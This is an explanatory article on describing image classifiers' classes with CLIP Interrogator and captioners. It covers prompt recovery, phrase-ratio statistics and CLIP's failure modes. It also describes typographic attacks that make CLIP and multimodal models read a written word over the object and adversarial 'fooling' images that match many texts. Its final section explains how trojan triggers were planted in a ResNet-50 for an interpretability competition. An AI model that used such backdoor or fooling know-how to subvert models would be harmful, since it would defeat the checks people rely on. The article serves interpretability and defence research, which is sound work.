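Suppose the image classifier gives "landslide" 0.45 and "earthquake" 0.40, while the text classifier gives them 0.15 and 0.70. With $w = 0.5$, the average is 0.30 for "landslide" and 0.55 for "earthquake", so adding the text changes the prediction from "landslide" to "earthquake". With a suitable $w$, combining the classifiers improved accuracy on both tasks for BLIP and CLIP Interrogator text, but the older captions made almost no difference.

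This gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging two networks that differ only in their random seed often helps too. Together with the lead on disaster types, though, it indicates that the text contains information the image classifiers didn't use. That information improves accuracy but makes the text a worse explanation of what the classifiers learned. If MobileNetV2 labels a picture "landslide" and the text contains "earthquake", the text may well be right about the picture, but it doesn't describe what MobileNetV2 responded to.

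### Recovering prompts and regenerating pictures

Most tests of CLIP Interrogator evaluate its text for individual images, not for classes. Researchers either give the text to an image generator and compare the new picture with the original, or start from a generated picture and check whether the text matches the prompt used to make it.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP Interrogator with the paper's own method, PEZ, which uses no captioner or phrase list. PEZ starts with a few vectors, usually eight, and finds the nearest token to each. It then computes how to change those tokens' embeddings to raise their CLIP similarity with the picture, applies that change to the vectors, and repeats the process 3,000 times. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 2 to generate pictures from each method's prompts, then compared them with the originals using a larger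 CLIP model that neither method had used.

| Text | Web images | Everyday photographs | Celebrity portraits | AI-generated art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Interrogator, about 77 tokens | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| The same without the BLIP caption | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.737 |
| CLIP Interrogator, 16 tokens | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.491 | 0.671 |
| CLIP Interrogator, 8 tokens | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
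| PEZ, 8 tokens | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |

Removing the caption lowers the score only slightly overall and raises it on portraits, so the phrases alone provide most of the information this test measures. Results are weakest on portraits, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the phrase list having too few words for real faces.

However, PEZ does nearly as well with text that is partly gibberish. Its prompts mix real words such as "campfire" with fragments and emoji. *User-friendly Image Editing with Minimal Text Input* (2023) gives an example that begins "daughters rowland pino percy lovely horses". That paper found that PEZ prompts usually had higher CLIP similarity to the picture than BLIP captions did, but the captions mostly worked better for editing the picture.

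Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, found a similar mismatch. They generated pictures from 100 real prompts and tried to recover the prompts with several methods that search for text with high CLIP similarity. All of these methods found texts that CLIP scored above the true prompts. But when a separate language model was used to measure similarity to the true prompts, PEZ, one of the search methods, scored 0.346, while plain captions from BLIP-2 scored 0.397. For a picture of a goblin, one search method included "criticalrole", the name of a web series about the game Dungeons & Dragons. CLIP Interrogator wasn't in the comparison. It also searches for text with high CLIP similarity, but its phrase list rules out most of the gibberish.

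A direct test of whether CLIP Interrogator finds the right phrases comes from Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*. They collected 61,467 prompts with their pictures and split each prompt into a subject and the style phrases after it, about eleven per prompt. They then gave CLIP Interrogator a list of all 77,616 style phrases in the collection, so the correct ones were always available. To score the overlap between the true phrases $A$ and the recovered phrases $B$, they used the Jaccard similarity:

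$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of eleven phrases with one in common score 1/21, or about 0.05.

| Method | Phrase overlap | Image similarity | Human rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP caption | 0.00 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| BLIP trained further on prompts | 0.14 | 0.74 | 3.20 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.01 | 0.77 | 2.95 |
| PromptStealer | 0.43 | 0.80 | 4.45 |

PromptStealer is Shen and colleagues' own system, which trains one network to write the subject and another to detect common style phrases. CLIP Interrogator nearly matches its image similarity but gets almost none of the phrases right. Phrases must match exactly, so "digital art" and "digital painting" count as different. But wrong phrases also made the new pictures visibly less accurate. In one case CLIP Interrogator added "looks like alison brie", and three of the four new pictures looked more like that actress.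 Human raters scored CLIP Interrogator below the retrained captioner, even though the captioner had lower image similarity, but they rated only ten pictures.

All of these image similarities come from CLIP models, which might favour text chosen by CLIP. In *PROVE*, Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) also measured similarity with DINO, a vision model trained without text. CLIP Interrogator still beat BLIP on everyday photographs, scoring 0.520 against 0.426 with FLUX.1 as the image generator and 0.505 against 0.480 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The phrases therefore add something that a model other than CLIP can detect, but how much depends on the generator. A modern vision-language model with plain instructions did better, scoring 0.578 with FLUX.1 and 0.597 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its text was also closer to the true prompts of AI-generated art, with a similarity of 0.466 when the generator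 was FLUX.1, against 0.328 for CLIP Interrogator and 0.288 for BLIP.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. In Buchnick and colleagues' tests, CLIP Interrogator beat a vision-language model on three of five collections when scored by CLIP similarity, but lost on all five when scored by DreamSim, a measure designed to agree with human judgements of similarity.

A high similarity between the original and the regenerated picture shows that the text and the generator together were enough to reproduce whatever the measure responds to. It doesn't show that each phrase is true or that a person could understand it. The generator also fills in what the text leaves out. Given only "a husky", it may draw snow because huskies in its training pictures were often in snow. If the original also has snow, this raises the similarity even though the text doesn't include it. A small detail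 such as a red collar, on the other hand, takes up few pixels and hardly changes the overall similarity, even if a classifier relies on it.

### From single pictures to a class

Even a perfect description of each picture wouldn't be enough to identify what sets a class apart, since a phrase may fit most pictures in a class simply because it fits most pictures in general. In Shen and colleagues' collection of 61,467 prompts, "artstation" appears 46,357 times and "highly detailed" appears 26,818 times. Both would rank near the top of a phrase count for almost any subject in that collection.

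The remedy is to divide a phrase's rate in the class by its rate in other classes. Let $n_c(f)$ be the number of pictures of class $c$ whose text contains the phrase $f$, and $N_c$ the number of pictures of that class. Writing $\bar c$ for all the other classes together, the ratio is

$$r(f,c) = \frac{n_c(f)/N_c}{n_{\bar c}(f)/N_{\bar c}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the phrase is no more common in the class than elsewhere. The table shows invented counts for 200 photographs of huskies and 1,800 of other dogs.

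| Phrase | Huskies | Other dogs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog portrait | 150 (75%) | 1,260 (70%) | 1.1 |
| snow | 120 (60%) | 90 (5%) | 12 |
| thick fur | 90 (45%) | 270 (15%) | 3 |
| sled race | 24 (12%) | 9 (0.5%) | 24 |
| red collar | 20 (10%) | 180 (10%) | 1 |
| aurora borealis | 2 (1%) | 0 (0%) | undefined |

"Dog portrait" is the most common phrase for huskies, but it barely distinguishes them from other dogs. "Snow" is less common but appears twelve times as often for huskies as for other dogs. Before we see any text, the odds that a photograph from this collection shows a husky are 200 to 1,800, or 1 to 9. If the text contains "snow", we multiply the odds by 12 and get 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. With "dog portrait", the probability rises only from 10% to about 11%.

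BERT could learn such differences because it had thousands of labeled disaster texts. A person reading the output for one photograph doesn't know which phrases are common everywhere. A table of ratios provides some of that information and, unlike BERT's weights, is readable by people.

The ratio has problems too, mostly with rare phrases. "Aurora borealis" appears twice, both times for huskies, so the formula divides by zero. A common fix is to add a half to each count and one to each total, but here that gives a ratio of about 45, the highest in the table. If we scattered two occurrences at random over the 2,000 photographs, both would land on huskies about one time in a hundred. With 100,000 phrases on the list, this can easily happen for many of them. It is safer to require a minimum count, and to choose phrases using half of the photographs and check their ratios on the other half.

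Ranking by the difference between the two rates instead puts "snow" first, at 55 percentage points, and "sled race" well behind, at 11.5. The ratio favours phrases that are rare elsewhere, while the difference favours phrases that cover much of the class, so it makes sense to report both. Neither measures whether a phrase is true, because the count for "sled race" can be high even if no photograph shows a sled.

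Counts of phrases from best mode can also be too low, because that mode skips phrases that are redundant with earlier ones. One can instead score each phrase separately, by averaging its similarity to the images in the class and subtracting its average for the other classes. The subtraction removes the advantage of phrases that CLIP scores highly for almost any picture.

Finally, the result depends on which other classes are used for comparison. Huskies stand out from other dogs for snow and fur. If the other classes were cars and chairs, "dog portrait" might appear in only 1% of their texts, which would raise its ratio from 1.1 to 75. Both comparisons are valid, but which one is useful depends on the question. Finding what might separate huskies from malamutes, for example, requires counting phrases for malamutes. A language model can compare two sets of captions without a fixed phrase list,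 but it also needs a suitable second set.

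## Errors that come from CLIP and from captioners

Comparing a class with other classes removes phrases that fit almost any picture, but not mistakes that CLIP or a captioner makes more often for one class than for another. If a captioner tends to mention sleds when it describes pictures of huskies, "sled" will have a high ratio for huskies even if the photographs contain no sleds. The sled will then look like a spurious feature that the classifier may have learned.

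Several of these mistakes can be fixed, though some fixes reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, multimodal language models still made some of the same mistakes, most of them less often.

### Writing in the picture

CLIP learned from web pictures, where a product and its printed name often appear together. Its image encoder therefore responds to a written word partly as it does to the thing itself. OpenAI found a unit in CLIP that responds to spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another unit responds to piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, and the researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating it. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and it can be done with pen and paper.

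Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, measured how closely CLIP's image encoder links written words to the things they name. They ran both photographs and images of written class names through the image encoder, then matched each photograph to a name without using the text encoder. The match was correct for 10.6% of ImageNet photographs and 15.6% of photographs of places, compared with less than 0.3% for guessing.

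*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test with real handwriting. It uses 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. For comparison, it also includes copies with the word painted over. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word.

| Model | Word painted over | Word visible |
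|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a successor to CLIP | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP had only two options, so an accuracy of 40.1% means it chose the written word more often than the object. CLIP Interrogator's documentation recommends this model for Stable Diffusion 1. For Stable Diffusion 2, it recommends ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B, which scored 63.0% with the word visible. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points, and larger notes lowered it more.

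The LLaVA models use a CLIP image encoder that scores only 33.9% by itself, so the language model makes up for part of the weakness. Larger models don't always score higher, though. The 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 scored 71.0%, well below the smaller LLaVA.

Text in the images can make a class description misleading in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose a tour company supplied many of the husky photographs, each with the watermark "sled tours" in a corner. CLIP may then rank "sled race" highly for huskies because of those words. The classifier may well rely on the watermark, since it is a regular pattern in a fixed place, but the description mentions sleds. Someone who tests the classifier on pictures of sleds will find no effect and may wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

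One remedy is to remove information about writing from the embeddings. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix $W$ that maps CLIP's 512-number embeddings to 256 numbers, and compared $W f_V(x)$ with $W f_T(t)$ instead of the original embeddings. The training moved the embedding of a photograph closer to that of the same photograph with a word printed on it, and moved the embedding of the printed photograph away from that of the word. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, but fell from 56.7% to 50.4% on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

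Later methods take much less work. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists earlier defences that retrain the model, learn a projection like the one above, or add a learned token to the text. Its method changes the model's attention heads, components that decide how much each patch of the picture contributes to the embedding. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found a way to use unlabelled pictures to identify the heads that respond to writing. They collected the pictures that most strongly activate each head's features. If those pictures have little in common except writing, the head probably responds to writing, and the method stops it from passing on information from the patches.

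The table gives averages over five CLIP models. The middle column uses the photographs by Materzyńska and colleagues, and the last column uses RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs with misleading words.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Materzyńska's photographs | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Learned token in the text | 81.4% | 67.8% | 63.6% |
| *Dyslexify* | 81.3% | 63.7% | 66.1% |
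| Liu and colleagues, always on | 80.5% | 82.4% | 69.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, on when needed | 81.4% | 76.8% | 67.7% |

The last version switches a head off only if its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. This keeps most of the benefit with almost no downside.

*ASAP* (Huang, Ueno and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for analysing a classifier that separates real from AI-generated pictures. The tool uses the projection by Materzyńska and colleagues because text information in the embeddings could make it harder to find the pixels that matter.

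For a class description, it is better to score the phrases both with and without such a defence, because a reader who saw only the corrected scores would miss a watermark that the classifier relies on. If the score for "sled race" drops sharply once the model ignores writing, the phrase probably came from writing, and someone should check the photographs for a watermark.

### Which word belongs to which object

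CLIP is good at detecting that a picture contains something red and something blue, but poor at telling which object is which color. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a large test of this, called ARO, in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. In one part, a model gets a picture and chooses between a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and the same caption with the two adjectives swapped. Across 28,748 cases, CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time and BLIP 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

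CLIP and BLIP both did badly on relations. CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs, while BLIP scored 66% and 56%. For a picture of a horse eating grass, BLIP gave 81% probability to "the grass is eating the horse". These scores come from matching pictures with given captions, so they don't measure how often BLIP would write such a sentence.

The cause seems to lie in the training task. A model can usually match a picture with its own caption among thousands of unrelated ones just by detecting which things are present. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed this by shuffling the words within the captions of two standard collections. Most models still found the right pictures almost as often.

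However, many of ARO's wrong captions are implausible, so a model can reject them without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (2023) reports that Vera, a text-only model, got 82.6% on the attribute test. Much of BLIP's 88% may therefore come from rejecting implausible captions. CLIP's 62% is poor even though it could have used the same shortcut.

A stricter test comes from Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*. They made 1,776 pairs of pictures that differ in a single detail, such as the colour of one tin, with only 8% of the pixels changing on average. Each picture $x_1, x_2$ has its own caption $t_1, t_2$. A model passes if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones:

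$$\min\{\cos(x_1,t_1),\,\cos(x_2,t_2)\} > \max\{\cos(x_1,t_2),\,\cos(x_2,t_1)\}$$

Four scores can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of these put the two correct pairings above the two incorrect ones, so random scores would pass 16.7% of the time. The best of the 22 CLIP-type models reached 13.9% overall.

When one object changed colour, the models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the cases. When two objects swapped colours, 21 of the 22 models passed at most 5.8%, while DreamLIP, whose training pictures had detailed captions, passed 18.6%.

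This limits what we can conclude from a compound phrase. If CLIP scores "red collar" highly for huskies, the photographs probably contain something red, and probably collars, but the red thing could be a sled. A researcher who edits the collars to test the classifier would then be changing the wrong object. It is safer to score "red" and "collar" separately as well, and to look at a sample of the photographs before treating the compound as a finding.

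A technical fix also exists, because CLIP's embeddings do contain information about which colour belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found this in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, using simple computer-generated scenes with two objects. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings named the colour of a given object correctly 96% of the time, and one trained on text embeddings was correct every time. CLIP itself was only 58% accurate when choosing between the right caption and one with the colours swapped.

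The two encoders seem to store the pairing in different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore learned a matrix $A$ that transforms the text embedding before the comparison, so the score becomes $f_V(x) \cdot A f_T(t)$. They trained $A$ on correct and scrambled captions, without changing CLIP. Accuracy on the simple scenes rose from 58% to 95%.

The gain was smaller on real photographs, where accuracy on ARO's attribute test rose from 63% to 69%, and the matrix slightly lowered accuracy at naming single objects. It is also unclear how much training on scrambled captions helps. Delisle and Perona tested NegCLIP, which retrains all of CLIP on such captions, and it passed only 7.0% of their cases.

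Multimodal language models do better but are still unreliable. Winoground, an older test with the same pass rule, uses pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order. CLIP ViT-B/32 passes 7.5% of it. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports 69.75% for GPT-4.1, and *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports 66.0% as the best result for an open model.

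Winoground's paired pictures usually differ in much more than the arrangement, which makes them easier to tell apart. On 200 of the more tightly controlled CompoSET cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best ones can probably do better.

### Phrases that match a class without describing it

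A phrase can score highly for a class even if it mentions nothing visible. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, looked for the descriptions that CLIP-type models score highest. They trained a language model, Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning. It wrote descriptions of a class and received a reward for each description $t$, based on its similarity to the pictures $D_c$ of that class:

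$$R(t) = \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{x \in D_c} \tau \cos(x,t) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Here $\tau$ and $\beta$ are constants, and the KL term keeps the text readable by penalising it for straying far from what Mistral would normally write. Apart from this penalty, the reward is the average similarity of a phrase to a class, which someone might also use to rank phrases for a class description.

For flowers, CLIP's accuracy rose from 63.3% with 80 standard templates, such as "a photo of a", to 73.7% with the trained model's descriptions. But 45% of the descriptions contained no useful information about the flower. Of the rest, 64% gave only facts not visible in the picture, such as where the plant grows. Only about a fifth of all the descriptions described the flower's appearance.

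CLIP classified flowers with 73.5% accuracy using only the non-visual facts, compared with 66.9% using the descriptions of appearance. A likely reason is that web pages about a flower often give its family and native region, so CLIP learned to associate that kind of text with pictures of the flower.

The problem varies by model and subject. For birds, 84% of CLIP's descriptions were informative, and 64% of those mentioned something visible. Only 5% of SigLIP's descriptions of aircraft were informative. SigLIP's best-scoring texts about chihuahuas became personal stories about a dead pet called Huey. These percentages are approximate because ChatGPT categorized the descriptions, and it agreed with human judgements 86 to 88% of the time.

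Comparing a class with other classes removes texts such as "click to enlarge", which should fit huskies and malamutes about equally. It doesn't remove facts like "native to Siberia", because CLIP associates them with some breeds more than others.

Excluding those requires restricting the phrase list to things that a person could point to in a picture. Using a second CLIP-type model also helps, because a phrase that ranks highly with both models is less likely to reflect one model's training data. In a sample of 200 descriptions, CLIP's texts about flowers most often mentioned family and size, while those for ALIGN, a similar model from Google, more often mentioned parts and colours.

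### Pictures that match too many phrases

The reverse problem is a picture that scores highly with many unrelated phrases. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) made such pictures on purpose in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*. They chose a set of texts and repeatedly adjusted a picture's pixels to raise its similarity to whichever text it matched least. Raising the lowest score, rather than the average, forces the picture to match every text.

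One picture made this way for 25 ImageNet classes had a higher similarity to the class names than 99.9% of the real photographs of those classes. It also scored higher than 87% of the photographs in the other 975 classes, which the researchers hadn't targeted. Some of these pictures look like noise, while others look like ordinary photographs with odd patterns on top. BLIP and SigLIP were also vulnerable.

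Nobody is likely to have hidden such pictures in a collection of huskies. But the experiment shows that a high similarity doesn't guarantee a visible match, and a few unusual pictures can raise the class average for many phrases at once. One precaution is to subtract each picture's own average over all the phrases in the list $L$:

$$\tilde s(x,t) = \cos(x,t) - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t' \in L} \cos(x,t')$$

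Freiberger and colleagues' figures show how this would work. They compared ten famous paintings with the ten titles. The Mona Lisa has a similarity of 0.32 to its own title and an average of 0.15 over all ten, so subtracting the average leaves 0.17 for its title. Their strongest fooling picture has a similarity of 0.54 or 0.55 to every title, so subtracting its average leaves no more than about 0.01 for any title. The correction is weaker if a picture matches only a few dozen phrases on a list of 100,000, because those matches barely change the average.

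The researchers tested two defences of their own. The first moved CLIP's text and image embeddings, which lie in separate regions of its space, closer together. This cut the fooling picture's success from 99.9% to 3.2%, but a new picture made against the adjusted model still beat 63% of the photographs. The second was a detector that recognised one type of fooling picture with 99% accuracy. The first defence may be enough for class descriptions, where there is usually no attacker.

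### When nothing on the list fits

A ranking always has a top phrase, even if none of the phrases is true. Freiberger and colleagues also compared a picture of random noise with the ten painting titles. The noise had a similarity of 0.18 or lower to every title, while each real painting had a similarity of about 0.3 to its own title. The best match for the noise was the Mona Lisa, which gets a probability of about 78% if we apply a softmax with a scaling factor of 100 to the ten similarities.

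The obvious remedy is to have the program report nothing when the similarity itself is below a threshold. For these paintings, a threshold of 0.23 would separate correct pairs from incorrect ones, since every correct pair scores at least 0.27 and no incorrect pair scores above 0.20. But famous paintings are an easy case, because CLIP's training data probably includes them many times with their titles. For ordinary photographs and phrases, the scores of correct and incorrect pairs overlap, and the right threshold also depends on the CLIP model. A threshold also doesn't exclude fooling pictures, because they score at least as high as real ones.

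Typical similarity scores also differ between phrases, so it is better to set a separate threshold for each one. We can measure a phrase's similarity to a large set of unrelated pictures and accept the phrase for a new picture only if its similarity to that picture is higher than its similarity to, say, 99% of the unrelated ones. But with 100,000 phrases on the list, about 1,000 would pass by chance for any picture. A long list therefore needs a much stricter threshold, or it has to be shortened.

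Another option is to add plain texts to the list as competitors. When "random noise image" was among the texts, the noise picture had a similarity of 0.28 to it, far above its similarity to any painting title. In a study of huskies, researchers would count the collar only if "a husky with a red collar" scored higher than "a husky". This isn't a complete safeguard, because a longer text can match better without being more informative. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that adding "Click to enlarge" to a plain template raised SigLIP's accuracy on dog breeds from 77.2% to 78.2%.

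A threshold also doesn't help with the artists and styles that fill CLIP Interrogator's lists, because these can have a high similarity to a photograph. They take up space that could have gone to visible features, as in the output that named Makoto Shinkai six times. The simplest solution is to rank artists and styles separately from visible features, so that an artist's name can't displace a feature such as a collar.

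A multimodal language model can answer "none of these", but only if the question allows it. When it has to choose between options, their order can affect the answer. Delisle and Perona asked Gemini Flash which of two pictures matched a caption. The model was right 76.5% of the time when the correct picture came first and 30.0% when it came second. They asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. Any study that uses such a model to check phrases should do the same.

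### What captioners add and leave out

The words already in a caption affect the next one. After "a husky pulling a", the word "sled" is likely almost regardless of what the picture shows, because it usually comes next in the training captions. If the picture is unclear, the influence of the text can outweigh the visual evidence, and the caption then names an object that isn't there. Researchers call this object hallucination. A common measure of it, CHAIR, compares the objects named in captions with the objects that people have marked in the pictures:

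$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{objects named but absent}}{\text{all objects named}}$$

When captioners add objects that aren't in the picture, they tend to add ones that usually accompany the class. For class descriptions, this is worse than a random error because those objects are also the best candidates for spurious features, so a researcher can mistake the captioner's error for a finding about the classifier. The error is easy to check for. If "sled" appears in 24 of 200 husky captions, someone can look at those 24 pictures in a few minutes, or run an object detector on them.

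Captioners similarly infer people's gender from the setting. Suppose 80% of the training captions for snowboarders with hidden faces contain the word "man". A captioner that has learned this perfectly gives "man" a probability of 0.8 for such pictures. If it always outputs the most probable caption, 100% of its captions for them will contain "man".

If a researcher uses the captions to test whether a snowboarding classifier works better for men, the result may reflect the captioner more than the classifier, because the word "man" will partly indicate the presence of a snowboard. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" before counting avoids this. If the study is about gender, people should label gender in the pictures, with an option for pictures that don't show it.

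CLIP has associations of this kind too. OpenAI found a Middle East unit in CLIP that is also associated with terrorism, and an immigration unit that responds to Latin America. A phrase list that contains terms like "terrorism" or "immigration" can therefore produce offensive descriptions of ordinary photographs.

The details captioners leave out matter as much as the ones they get wrong. Beam search tends to produce safe sentences, so many different photographs may all get a caption like "a dog standing in the snow". Sampling several captions per picture picks up more details, but it also adds more false ones. Suppose a single caption mentions a collar 10% of the time when there is one and 2% of the time when there isn't. With ten independent captions per picture, the chance of at least one mention rises to 65% for pictures with a collar and 18% for pictures without.

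Keeping only the details that two captioners both mention can remove many of the errors. If the second captioner has the same rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both will mention a collar in 42% of the pictures that have one and in only about 3% of those that don't. But captioners often learn from the same collections, and agreement doesn't help with mistakes that have a shared cause.

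Related models tend to fail on the same pictures. In CompoSET, 17 of the 80 scenes were unusually hard for most of the 22 models. Agreement between captioners is therefore more convincing when they have different image encoders and were trained on different captions. The paper on Bias-to-Text, a keyword method described in a later section, also compares captioners.

### Medical, satellite and synthetic pictures

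CLIP and captioners learned mostly from everyday pictures and the text that accompanies them. In 2021, Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP, without extra training, was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue and counting objects in synthetic scenes. It recognised handwritten digits with 88% accuracy, worse than a linear classifier trained on raw pixels.

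A captioner has the added problem that it always produces a caption, even for an image it can't describe well. For a stained tissue sample, it may describe a purple pattern or a flower, because its training captions contain few better words. If such captions differ between two classes of tissue, they could still reflect a real visual difference, but a doctor couldn't tell from the words what it is.

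Models trained on medical or satellite images are a better choice where they exist. Otherwise, one can first test CLIP on a small labelled set. If CLIP can't distinguish tissue that contains a certain cell type from tissue that doesn't, its similarity scores for that cell type's name are useless for describing the class.

CLIP's image embeddings may still be useful when matching them to text fails. Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP could detect a red sphere in synthetic scenes with many green spheres and red cubes. Matching the images to captions did no better than guessing. A linear classifier trained on the same image embeddings was right more than 80% of the time, even with 35 objects in the scene. For a specialised feature, a linear classifier trained on a few hundred labelled examples may therefore work better than any phrase.

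Pictures made by activation maximisation need particular care because they can be further from ordinary photographs than any medical scan. Freiberger and colleagues made one of their fooling pictures by changing each pixel value in a normal photograph by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person can still recognise the original, but CLIP's embeddings of the two images had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. The researchers optimised that picture against CLIP itself, so pictures optimised against another classifier may cause smaller errors. Before relying on CLIP's phrases for activation-maximisation pictures, one can make some for a few classes whose features are already known and check whether the phrases name those features.

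## Describing hidden triggers in a sabotaged classifier

Someone who captions a picture made by activation maximisation usually has no way to check the caption. If the classifier's faults were planted, the people who planted them can check it. The task is still realistic because such a classifier behaves almost normally on ordinary pictures, as one with an unknown fault would. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute applied their method, FEUD, to the trojaned ResNet-50 from the first section. They recovered a pattern for each trojan and ran CLIP Interrogator on the patterns. *FEUD = Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion* (Moore and Shriver, 2024) includes twelve of the resulting sentences, which readers can compare with the true triggers.

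### How the triggers were planted

Casper and colleagues planted the trojans by training the network for two more passes over ImageNet after tampering with a few of the images. They picked the target class, the wrong label that the trigger produces, at random. There are three types of trigger:

- A patch is a small picture, such as a smiley face, pasted into a photograph. The researchers pasted each patch into one in every 3,000 training images. They varied its colours and blurred its edges so that the network couldn't simply learn to detect a sharp border.
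- A style changes the whole image, for example by redrawing a piggy bank in the colours and textures of jellybeans. Each style also went into one in 3,000 images.
- A natural feature is an object that was already in the photograph, such as a fork. Here the researchers changed only the labels, for about one image in 1,500.

Each patch or style affected roughly 430 of ImageNet's training images, and each natural feature roughly 850. Two of the four patches and two of the four styles work only on images from one source class. For instance, a green star makes the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan but should not change its labels for images of other classes.

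The natural features are the most similar to the spurious features that a classifier picks up by accident. They are also the least reliable triggers, producing the target label in 31% to 43% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for patches and styles. The correct description of a natural trigger is also a little less certain. For example, photographs of forks often contain plates and food, so the network may also have learned to respond to some of those.

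Success on this test may not carry over to ordinary faults. Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, which could make them easier to find.

### People named the triggers better than CLIP

Casper and colleagues used the trojans to compare nine methods that make or select pictures to set off a given fault. For each method, they showed 100 people ten pictures per trigger and asked which of eight options the pictures resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. They chose wrong options similar to the right one in colour or meaning, to make the choice moderately difficult.

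With the best single method, people found the right answer 47% of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together and were right 49% of the time. No method worked well for styles.

Casper and colleagues also put the questions to CLIP, hoping it could be a cheaper replacement for the survey. Averaged over the nine methods, people chose the right option 29% of the time, while CLIP gave it a probability of only 13%, about the same as guessing. For the method that worked best with people, CLIP's average was 6%.

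A share of people and an average probability aren't quite the same measure, but the gap is large. Difficulty matching pictures to words doesn't fully explain it, because the options for patches and styles were pictures, so CLIP only had to compare images with images.

Some of CLIP's high scores are also suspicious. The TABOR method produced pictures that the researchers describe as essentially random noise, yet CLIP gave "sandwich" a probability of 63% for TABOR's sandwich pictures. Only 12% of people chose it. CLIP also favoured "sandwich" for most of the other methods' pictures of that trigger. This looks like the problem from the previous section, where a softmax gives one label a high probability even if nothing on the list fits.

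People can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. For the jellybean style, 45% chose correctly from TABOR's pictures, the best result of any method for that trigger. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than the others. Without options to choose from, people probably would not have answered "jellybeans".

### How FEUD turns a pattern into words

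The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024, invited researchers to beat the 49%. Entrants had to submit ten pictures or texts for each of the twelve triggers, and the organisers then surveyed 100 people, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. In a second challenge, entrants could use any method to identify four secret triggers, all natural features. FEUD came second of the four entries in the main competition.

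The first of FEUD's three stages uses activation maximisation to find a pattern that makes the network predict the target class. FEUD inserts the pattern, a small square of 64 by 64 pixels by default, into photographs and adjusts it to raise the target's probability.

The difficulty is that a trigger isn't the only thing that raises this probability. If the target is "bullfrog", a picture of a bullfrog works very well. FEUD therefore adds a penalty for patterns that resemble the target class, using five pictures of its typical features for comparison. It also favours smooth patterns with strong contrast, which people find easier to recognise. Writing $x_p$ for a photograph $x$ with the pattern $p$ inserted, $c$ for the target class and $D_c$ for the five pictures, the search minimises something like

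$$-\log P(c \mid x_p) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{sim}(p, D_c) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{roughness}(p) - \lambda_3\,\mathrm{contrast}(p)$$

where the constants $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set the importance of each term. If $\lambda_1$ is too small, the result is a bullfrog. If it is too large, the search may avoid a real trigger that happens to look like the target.

In the second stage, CLIP Interrogator describes the pattern. In the third, a diffusion model called OpenJourney v4 uses both the pattern and the description to redraw the pattern as a more realistic picture. People can read the description, and it also influences what the final picture shows.

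### The twelve descriptions

The table shows each trigger, its target class and FEUD's description, leaving out the "there is a" or "there are" that begins all but one of the descriptions. The last column shows the share of people in the competition survey who identified the trigger. These percentages come from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on trojans.

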